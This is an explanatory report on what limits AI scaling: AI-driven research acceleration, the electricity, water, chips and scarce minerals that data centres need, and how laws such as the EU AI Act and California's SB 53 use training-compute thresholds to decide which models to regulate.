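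Cotra makes a similar point about the 10× boost that she thinks Anthropic's researchers have had. She means something more like giving every researcher ten days of working time for each day that passes than giving each one the help of ten people, since a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much. If she is right, AI labour adds something that extra human staff would not, perhaps because it shortens the steps that one person has to take in order.

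Human judgement could be another limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI might lack the "taste" to choose good research directions, so a developer could have plenty of AI labour but too few people to guide it. According to METR, AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments and training. It covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour, so the 49 percent does not account for the possibility that AI researchers generate ideas faster than a developer can test them. If experiments were a serious bottleneck, an acceleration would be less likely than in the simulations.

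Most of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured came from scale-dependent innovations, whose advantages grow with compute. If compute stopped growing, those advantages would stop growing too, even with no drop in research effort. Past rates of efficiency progress come from a period when compute was growing quickly, so they could overstate how fast efficiency would improve if compute were fixed. AI researchers might still find methods that work well at the existing scale, but there is little historical evidence about how much progress that would bring.

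Acceleration could also be confined to certain abilities. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow capabilities, such as optimising code for a benchmark, from the broader ones that most work requires. AI could quickly get better at making training more efficient but improve much more slowly at other things. METR's result is consistent with both narrow and broad acceleration, since it comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

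METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of any that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the following 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The conclusion also assumes continued access to more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, and that shortages of electricity or capital could slow that growth.

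## Will electricity and water limit the growth of AI?

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and data centres often remove that heat by evaporating water. A shortage of electricity or water could therefore limit how many chips developers can run.

### How much electricity a training run needs

The energy a training run uses is its total chip time multiplied by the power each chip draws:

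energy = (training compute ÷ useful operations per second per chip) × watts per chip

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It draws about 1,400 watts, including its share of server and cooling power.

1. Dividing 10^27 by 4 × 10^14 gives 2.5 × 10^12 seconds of chip time.
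2. Multiplying that by 1,400 watts gives 3.5 × 10^15 joules, or about 1 terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours.
3. Spreading the work over 100 days takes about 290,000 chips and 400 megawatts (MW) of power.

Newer chips need less electricity for the same training run. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes a data centre that SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, built in Memphis. Its first cluster had about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors, equivalent to 278,000 H100s, and drew 239 MW before cooling. If these chips ran at the same 40 percent of peak speed, and cooling and other losses added 20 percent, the training run would use about 0.7 TWh, or 300 MW for 100 days. Training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones would roughly halve the energy and the power needed over 100 days, because the chips process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast.

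### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year. At that rate, they would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. The study estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow. It measured chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

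| Constraint | Estimated supply in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

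Latency limits training because data has to pass through a model's layers one after another, so each training step takes some minimum time. Developers can process more tokens in each step, but beyond a certain point this helps very little.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was probably feasible by 2030 and that power would run short first, followed by chips. It estimated the power needed by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on a cluster with 27 MW of capacity. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but more efficient chips would reduce the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit numbers by a factor of two and longer training runs by a factor of three. Power would therefore have to grow only about 200-fold, to roughly 6 GW.

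To estimate supply, Epoch AI assumed that US data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW. If one company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and used 80 percent of its share for a single training run, that run would have about 8 GW.

Whether the run would have enough power depends on the 80 percent assumption. Epoch AI later estimated that training, experiments and inference each took about a third of AI's power. If a run got a third of the company's share, it would have only 3.3 GW of the 6 GW it needed.

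Later forecasts of demand are similar. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 500 systems and found that the power needs of the leading ones had doubled every year. If that trend continues, the largest will need 9 GW by June 2030. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, forecast that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW.

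### What companies had built by late 2026

Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, was the largest AI data centre in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for computing equipment. That is more than the average demand of the city of San Diego, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site had 824 MW. These are estimates, and about one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Still, the industry seems to have reached the low end of the range projected for a single site in 2030 more than three years early.

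A 6 GW training run in 2030, the top of that range, would need several linked sites or a project that is not yet on Epoch AI's list of planned data centres. The largest site on the list, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should have about 2,263 MW in 2028. The run would also need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, and the whole world had about 20.2 million in March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*.

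Chip supply is growing more slowly than training compute, which grows fourfold a year in the forecast. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The record for computing power at one site has grown faster, doubling every seven months by Epoch AI's count, or about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest run grew fourfold a year while chip sales grew 2.5-fold, its share of the world's AI chips would have to rise 1.6-fold every year. Developers can sustain fourfold growth for a while by concentrating chips on one run or training for longer, but not indefinitely.

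### How much electricity do data centres use?

Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA)'s April 2026 analysis, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Their consumption grew 17 percent that year, while consumption at AI-focused data centres grew 50 percent. The agency then expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030. Its November 2026 projection was 1,000 TWh, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the growth in consumption, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

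World electricity use should rise from 28,200 TWh in 2025 to 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres' share of the total would rise from 1.7 percent to 3 percent, accounting for just under a tenth of the growth. In the US, data centres would account for about half of the growth, according to Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026).

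AI's energy use has kept growing despite better efficiency. The IEA estimates that the energy used for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. But people now use AI for reasoning, video and long agent tasks, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

### Why power arrives late

Delivering electricity is often harder than generating enough of it. Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio* reports that a company can build a data centre in two or three years, while a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long. Transformers used to arrive 6 to 12 months after an order and now take 24 to 48 months. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grid can currently supply at its peak, though companies won't build all of them.

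The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that projects totalling more than 2,500 GW are waiting to connect to grids worldwide, including wind and solar farms, batteries and data centres. The agency thinks that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 GW of these projects connect in the near term. A data centre with a flexible connection might get power sooner by agreeing to use less when the grid is strained.

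Grid operators have to plan for peak demand, which is well above average use, and this leaves some room for data centres to fit around the grid's needs. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* gives the IEA's figure for total data-centre capacity as 120 GW. Using 485 TWh in a year averages 55 GW, less than half of that capacity. AI training is harder to fit in than this average suggests, because a site's load can swing by more than half its capacity within a second. Operators increasingly install batteries to smooth out the swings.

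Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power. For Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Work on the site began in early 2025, the first cluster was running by October, and the site had reached 946 MW by June 2026.

Few projects can match that speed, because turbines are also scarce. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025. A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden peaks, which the IEA estimates add 30 to 70 percent to the capacity developers have to install. Tom's Hardware puts US plans for on-site power at about 180 GW. But in April, the IEA expected only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centres worldwide by 2030, and found that about a fifth of the US projects had started clearing land or building.

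### Water is mainly a local limit

Evaporating a litre of water removes about 2.4 million joules of heat. A data centre cooled entirely by evaporation would therefore evaporate 1,500 litres for each megawatt-hour of electricity it used, or 3.6 million litres a day for a 100 MW site at full power. DevX gives about 2 million litres a day for a typical site of that size, of which 70 to 80 percent evaporates. That is plausible for a site that runs below full power or removes some of its heat without evaporation.

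At that rate, the 300 MW run on GB200s would use about 6 million litres of water a day, enough for 20,000 people if each uses 300 litres a day at home. A large city could probably supply this easily, but a small town in a dry region might struggle. TechSpot lists water use, noise and strain on the grid among the reasons for local opposition to data centres.

Cooling data centres takes a small share of the fresh water people use worldwide. Based on their 2025 electricity use, data centres would evaporate only about 0.7 cubic kilometres of water a year even if they removed all their heat that way, and people withdraw about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water each year. But a national or global surplus doesn't help a town whose wells are running low, because moving large amounts of water over long distances is expensive.

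Power stations can use more water than the data centres they supply. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity has to get rid of two units of heat for every unit of electricity. Doing this by evaporation uses up to 3,000 litres of water per megawatt-hour, twice the maximum for cooling the data centre. Wind and solar farms use very little water. A power station may draw its water from a different river basin than the data centre does, so the sum of the two is a poor measure of scarcity in either place.

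Chip factories need very pure water to rinse silicon wafers between manufacturing steps. A chip requires this water only while it is being made, and factories can recycle much of it. Water shortages are a risk because chip production is concentrated. Nvidia relies mainly on one manufacturer, TSMC, so a severe drought near its factories could reduce the supply of chips to developers everywhere.

Data centres can often avoid evaporating water by using fans and chillers, though this usually takes more electricity. Colossus 2, one of the largest data centres in the world, relies on air-cooled equipment. Water therefore affects where companies build and how much power they need, but it is unlikely to stop AI's growth overall.

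### Are chips or electricity scarcer?

For most of the world, the supplies of AI chips and electricity seem about equally tight. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026. If these chips used as much power per unit of computing as Colossus 2, they would need about 20 GW. According to Tom's Hardware, the IEA expects the world to add 120 GW of data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, about three-quarters of it for AI, or roughly 22 GW a year for AI.

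The balance would not last if chip supply kept growing at the current rate. Pilz and colleagues found that energy efficiency improved about 1.34-fold a year. The computing power of new chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the electricity needed to run each year's chips would nearly double annually. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the previous generation. That would postpone the problem if developers get close to that gain in practice.

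This calculation can't show that electricity is the tighter limit, because the IEA's projection already allows for shortages of memory and chip packaging. The agency expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, to last until at least the end of 2027.

In China, chips are clearly scarcer than electricity. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch AI estimated this in November 2026. Analysts measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much heat it could remove, and therefore how much power the site could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there. The site's substation can supply 304 MW, which supports the finding that electricity isn't limiting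 the site.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 relative to Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 14× |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6× |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 480 | 1,180 | 2.5× |

Weaker chips explain only a factor of 2.5 in this comparison. The rest of the gap comes from Colossus 2 using more power, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that Huawei lacks chips. Huawei's production figures are better evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output and fewer than Colossus 2 holds. Running all of them at Horinger's current efficiency would take about 2 GW, or 16 TWh a year, while China's electricity use is set to grow by around 520 TWh a year.

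Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that cheap energy lets China make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China can't make enough of the weaker chips either. Huawei does seem to be using more electricity to compensate for less efficient chips. Horinger's next building, planned for 2028, would add only about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, judging by Epoch AI's projections. But extra electricity helps only if Huawei can produce enough chips, and Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei's output.

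Chinese companies are still planning for many more chips. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, though the schedule depends on Huawei's output. That is half the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Trivium China (2026) calculates that operating projects account for only 7.46 percent of Inner Mongolia's planned investment in computing. Lin Boqiang of Xiamen University, quoted in *Leaders are hoping it will make up for its weakness in chips*, expects China's advantage in power to outweigh its weakness in chips by the late 2020s. Epoch AI's projections make that unlikely, because even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

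### Can developers buy their way past a power shortage?

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. At the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that data centres paid in Epoch AI's 2024 study, 0.7 TWh costs about $60 million, while estimates for the cost of GPT-6 Astra's training run were $500 million to $1 billion. Building power stations is also cheap compared with filling a data centre with chips. Colossus 2 cost about $38,000 per kilowatt of computing equipment, while the study's estimate for a gas plant without carbon capture was about $900 per kilowatt. Even with 70 percent spare capacity and another 40 percent for cooling, the plant would add only about 6 percent to the cost of the site.

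On this view, the supply of electricity for AI is not fixed, and developers can have as much as they are willing to pay and wait for. Some projects have even sped up. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gave late 2029 or 2030 as the expected completion date for Meta's Hyperion data centre, but Epoch AI's list from November 2026 gives 2028.

This argument may not hold for all developers at once. A company that pays extra can get a turbine sooner, but another customer then waits longer. Total supply rises only when manufacturers expand their factories, which takes years and depends on materials such as copper. Money can't always buy permits or local consent either.

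Time also matters more in AI than in most industries. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a developer that waits two years for a grid connection falls 16-fold behind the trend, even if it later gets all the power it wants. As data centres get larger and take longer to build, developers have to commit money before they know how useful the next generation of models will be.

Money for data centres could run out before electricity does. Large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected that spending to rise 75 percent in 2026. The agency says data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so construction now depends partly on whether investors still expect AI to pay off.

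## How much does AI depend on scarce minerals and gases?

AI chips are mostly silicon, one of the most common elements in the Earth's crust. But making and running them requires several materials that come from only a few mines, gas fields or refineries. A shortage of any of these could limit how much compute developers can build, just as a shortage of electricity could.

Most of the shares in the table are for 2025 and come from the US Geological Survey (USGS, 2026). The quartz figure is an older BloombergNEF estimate cited in Mining Weekly's *North Carolina quartz mine owner says Helene damage was minimal*.

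| Material | Main role in AI hardware | Largest producers | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for melting silicon | Two companies in Spruce Pine, US (over 80%) | None that is affordable for most uses |
| Helium | Cooling wafers, finding leaks | US 43%, Qatar 33%, Russia 9% | None for cooling wafers |
| Gallium | Lasers, radio chips, power electronics | China 99% | Silicon or indium phosphide in some parts |
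| Germanium | Optical fibre | China (share unknown) | Silicon or gallium arsenide in some electronics |
| Rare earths | Magnets, polishing | China 69% of mining | Usually less effective |
| Copper | Wiring and transformers | Chile 23%, Congo 14%, Peru 12% of mining; China 48% of refining | Aluminium in power cables |

### Why a cheap material can stop a chip plant

Suppose a plant sells $10 billion of chips a year and spends $20 million on helium. (Both numbers are invented.) If the price of helium triples, the plant pays another $40 million, or 0.4 percent of its sales. But if a tenth of its helium, normally priced at $2 million, doesn't arrive and nothing can replace it, the plant could lose a tenth of its output, worth $1 billion.

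Chip plants rarely run out because they can outbid almost any other buyer. This plant could pay a hundred times the normal price for the missing helium and still be far better off than without it. The shortage then falls on users who gain less from the material or can switch to something else.

Being able to outbid other users protects chip makers less when they use most of a material themselves. Goodin (2026), in *Helium and Rare Gases*, reports that semiconductors account for 67 percent of US krypton use, so in a krypton shortage chip makers would mostly be bidding against one another. An export ban can also keep a material from reaching the highest bidder.

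Stockpiles give the market time to adjust. A plant with six months' supply in reserve that loses half its deliveries can run normally for a year. Higher prices encourage recycling and new production, though a new mine or refinery usually takes years.

### The storm at the Spruce Pine quartz mines

Manufacturers melt silicon in quartz crucibles and draw out a large crystal, which they slice into wafers. Impurities in the crucible can get into the silicon. Quartz from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, is more than 99.999 percent pure, according to Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*. In April 2025 China announced quartz reserves of over 35 million tons, but initial tests reached a purity of only 99.995 to 99.998 percent, which means at least two to five times as much impurity as in Spruce Pine quartz. Manufactured quartz could also work, but it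 is expensive.

Both Spruce Pine companies stopped work on 26 September 2024, just before Hurricane Helene hit the town. One, Sibelco, had only minor damage and restarted on 10 October, according to Project Blue. Mining Digital's *Hurricane Helene Blow for US Quartz Mining & Chip Supplies* reports that the large wafer makers had enough stock for three to eight months. Even if both mines had stayed shut for two months, the world would have lost about 1.6 months of supply.

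Yearly prices show no effect from the storm. The best grades sold for up to $20,000 a ton in 2023, $17,000 in 2024 and $12,000 in 2025, as demand from solar-panel makers weakened. Nobody has shown that the closure reduced chip output or AI compute.

Two weeks is too short to be much of a test. GII Research, which sells market reports, says customers take 12 to 18 months to approve a new quartz supplier. If that is right, a long closure could use up the stocks before buyers could switch.

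### Helium after the attack on Qatar

The loss of Qatar's helium in 2026 was larger and has lasted much longer. Chip makers use helium to cool wafers, find tiny leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive chemicals. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports that Qatar stopped production at its Ras Laffan gas complex in early March, after Iranian strikes. Ras Laffan had supplied about a third of the world's helium. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz also blocked shipments from the Gulf.

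The main chip-making countries were badly exposed. Taiwan's chip makers got nearly 88 percent of their rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). South Korea got nearly 65 percent of its helium from Qatar. *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply* (Jacobs) recounts that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already disrupted supplies of helium and neon in 2022, and that South Korea responded by looking for other sources.

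By October 2026, helium spot prices had tripled. 凤凰网's *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (2026) reports $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, compared with a base price of about $330 in 2025.

Other suppliers replaced part of the loss. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reports that US exports had risen 70 percent since the war began. The US exported 38 million cubic metres in 2025, so a 70 percent increase would add about 27 million a year, or roughly two-fifths of Qatar's output. Some suppliers also drew on reserves in underground salt caverns. China temporarily banned helium exports in July, but it produces less than 2 percent of the world's helium, so the ban probably removed little from the market.

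Other gases can also replace at least some of the helium used for lifting, welding and diving, which together make up 30 percent of US use. Semiconductors, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres together account for 17 percent. Scientists who need helium to cool magnets can't switch to another gas. A supplier offered one University of Chicago laboratory half the helium it had used the year before, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript*.

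Newsmax's *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026) reports that in March a sales executive at VAT, a Swiss maker of components for chip-making equipment, said the helium shortage was already affecting production at his company and others. One of the three suppliers of Polar Semiconductor, a chip maker in Minnesota, rationed deliveries, but Polar kept running.

The output of AI processors shows no sign of a fall. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, ran its advanced 3- and 5-nanometre lines at full capacity in the second quarter, and its shipments rose, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). When every line is full, the number of machines, rather than the supply of helium, limits output. TSMC's third-quarter sales were 50 percent higher than a year earlier.

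The evidence for memory chips is weaker. Cyprus Mail's *Record chip sales threaten higher prices for phones, PCs and gaming* (2026) reports record memory revenue in the second quarter, but prices had risen sharply. The article attributes the rise to AI demand, though a helium shortage that reduced output would also have raised prices.

Helium could still become a problem later. Production and shipping had partly resumed by October, but Qatar has said that Ras Laffan needs at least three years to return to full operation, and the cavern reserves won't last indefinitely. New wells are also slow to add supply. According to CBS News, helium from a discovery in Minnesota will take years to reach the market even in the best case.

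### China's controls on gallium and germanium

AI processors are made mainly of silicon, not gallium. Manufacturers combine gallium with arsenic or nitrogen to make lasers, radio chips and power electronics. In a data centre, lasers send data between servers as light, and gallium nitride parts can help convert electricity to the voltages that chips need.

Gallium is plentiful in the ground, but working equipment to extract it is scarce. Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, estimates that the world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains over a million tons of gallium, enough for more than a thousand years of production at the current rate. Plants outside China could make about 120 tons a year, six times US consumption, but several stopped production years ago, and together they made only 9 tons in 2025.

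China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023 and banned exports of both to the US in December 2024. Before the ban, the price of gallium inside China had risen from $240 per kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). The average price of US gallium imports rose from $365 in 2023 to $580 in 2025.

US imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, to 25 tons, even though China's ban on gallium exports to the US was in force until November. Reported consumption was 19 tons, about the same as the year before. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) explains that the ban caused shortages and that some companies rerouted shipments through third countries. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by about a quarter, so some buyers may still have gone short. Price was hardly an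 obstacle, since all 25 tons cost only about $15 million.

Germanium supplies tightened more sharply. According to Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026), the average price of the metal in Europe rose from $1,392 per kilogram in 2023 to $4,100 in 2025. China's exports of the metal fell from 36.7 tons in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tons in the same months of 2025. US imports of the metal fell by two-thirds in 2025.

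AI uses germanium mainly in optical fibre, which carries data within and between data centres. Fibre makers use germanium dioxide and tetrachloride rather than the metal, and the US gets most of its dioxide from Belgium and Canada. Dioxide prices also nearly tripled, but US imports rose 55 percent in 2025, probably because buyers stocked up before possible tariffs. The loss of metal mattered more to makers of infrared lenses, some of whom can use a special glass instead.

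These controls raised costs, but there is no evidence that they reduced AI compute. xAI built the first cluster of Colossus 2 almost entirely while the ban was in force.

### Rare earths and the renewals of November 2026

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, and their largest use worldwide is in strong magnets. These magnets go into the motors of fans, pumps, hard drives and factory machines. Chip makers also polish wafers with cerium oxide and use yttrium oxide to protect equipment from corrosive gases.

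China mined 270,000 of the world's 390,000 tons of rare earths in 2025, according to Johnston's *Rare Earths* (2026). Its share is probably even larger at later stages of production. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) puts China's share at 91 percent of refining and 94 percent of magnet production, but gives no source for either figure.

In April 2025 China began controlling exports of seven rare earths, including terbium and dysprosium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. The controls stayed in force, though China later gave some exporters general licences. The average price of yttrium oxide rose 42 percent in 2025 and that of terbium oxide rose 24 percent, while that of dysprosium oxide fell 7 percent. The terbium and dysprosium figures are export prices before freight, so they may not show what buyers without access to licensed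 supplies paid. Nobody has linked these controls to a fall in AI chip output.

In October 2025, China announced broader rules that could have done more damage. They covered technology in which Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1 percent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025), so they might have reached chips and the machines that make them. In November 2025, before the rules had a real test, China suspended them for a year. It also suspended its ban on exporting gallium and germanium to the US.

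When the suspensions came up for renewal in November 2026, China extended the pause on the October 2025 rules to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), and the pause on the gallium and germanium ban to 27 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that exporters still need licences and that sales to the US military remain banned.

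The extensions left the rules unchanged, so they caused no new shortage. But two months is far too little time to build a refinery. In 2025, at least five companies were developing commercial US plants to process heavy rare earths such as terbium, but Johnston (2026) found in *Rare Earths (Heavy)* that none yet produced sustained commercial quantities. Light rare earths can replace heavy ones in several uses, though usually with worse results.

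So far, these minerals may have affected AI more through bargaining than through shortages. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) reports that, as part of the 2025 truce, the US agreed to delay a rule extending its export controls to companies half-owned by blacklisted firms. If China can use minerals to win looser controls on chips, the effect could be to increase Chinese developers' compute rather than reduce American developers' compute.

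### Copper for data centres and grids

Data centres need copper for wiring, as do the transformers and many of the cables that supply their power. The copper market is far larger and less concentrated than the others. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) puts world mine output in 2025 at 23 million tons and refined output, which includes recycled metal, at 29 million. Scrap provides about 30 percent of US supply, and aluminium can replace copper in power cables.

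Accidents at two giant mines, Grasberg in Indonesia and Kamoa-Kakula in Congo, took hundreds of thousands of tons of copper off the market in 2025, according to *RANKED*, a list of the largest copper mines. World mine output was still about the same as in 2024. The US price averaged a record $4.80 a pound, but analysts attributed the rise mainly to tariff uncertainty.

By a rough calculation, the price of copper matters little to AI developers. Assuming a data centre needs 50 tons of copper per megawatt, the copper costs about $530 per kilowatt at $4.80 a pound, compared with $38,000 per kilowatt for the whole of Colossus 2. Doubling the price would add about 1.4 percent to the cost of the site. On the same assumption, the 22 gigawatts of AI capacity that the world may add each year would take 1.1 million tons, or about 4 percent of refined output. Developers could probably outbid other buyers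 for that much copper, but they would still have to wait two to four years for a transformer made with it.

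## How do laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate?

Methods, data and inference compute all affect what a model can do, but most laws aimed at the most capable models identify them by training compute. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a law's duties apply to a model or its developer. It is meant to be a cheap first filter, because testing a model for dangerous abilities is slow, expensive and impossible until the model exists. With a threshold, regulators can find the few developers they need to question, and those developers know in advance that they will have duties.

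### Why lawmakers chose compute

Laws use training compute mainly because it correlates with capability. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that more capable models are more dangerous if someone misuses them, and that their failures do more harm because more people rely on these models.

The correlation is much weaker for any particular ability. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3. Small versions of the model scored close to zero, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A threshold therefore can't mark where a given dangerous ability will appear.

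Compute is also easy to calculate in advance. A developer that plans to train a model with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens can multiply those two numbers together, then by six, to get 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It therefore knows before training starts that the model will pass a threshold of 10^26. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check roughly how much computation was done without learning how the model works.

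Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers because large training runs are expensive. Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40 percent of its peak speed. Then a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, which few universities or start-ups could afford. A run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, and one of 10^23 FLOP costs about $140,000, which many of them could afford.

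Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk, since some models trained with a lot of it may be harmless and some small models may be dangerous. They think crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the results should determine which safety measures a developer needs. On this view, a somewhat inaccurate threshold can still be useful as long as the consequences of crossing it are modest.

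### The thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Status | Threshold (FLOP) | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | 10^25 | European Commission |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | In use | 10^23, as an indicator | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | State legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 10^26 | State legislature |
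| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | National government, by decree |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Bill in the US Congress | 10^26 | Commerce Department, upwards only |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 | Commerce Department, while in force |

The difference between the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds matters for many well-known models. GPT-4 and Llama 3 405B fall between them, while Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is above both.

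President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first of these rules. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, including planned ones, and to report how they protected the finished model from theft. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Donald Trump revoked the order when he returned to office, but the 10^26 threshold appears in later American laws and bills.

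### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. All providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with exemptions for some open models.

The Act doesn't use compute to define a general-purpose model, but the Commission added a compute threshold in its guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. This is only an indicator, so a model above 10^23 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, for example, would not count as general-purpose. Because the threshold is in guidelines, the Commission can change it without amending the Act.

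The second level applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities or reach could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then:

- notify the Commission, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will;
- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour;
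- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattacks.

The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. A provider can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its benchmark results and number of users. Until it does, the extra duties do not apply to that model.

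The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects. The AI Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it.

### What counts as training compute?

Whether a model near a threshold crosses it can depend on which computation the law counts. According to a recital, part of the EU Act's explanatory introduction, the count includes computation used for all activities meant to improve the model before release, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset.

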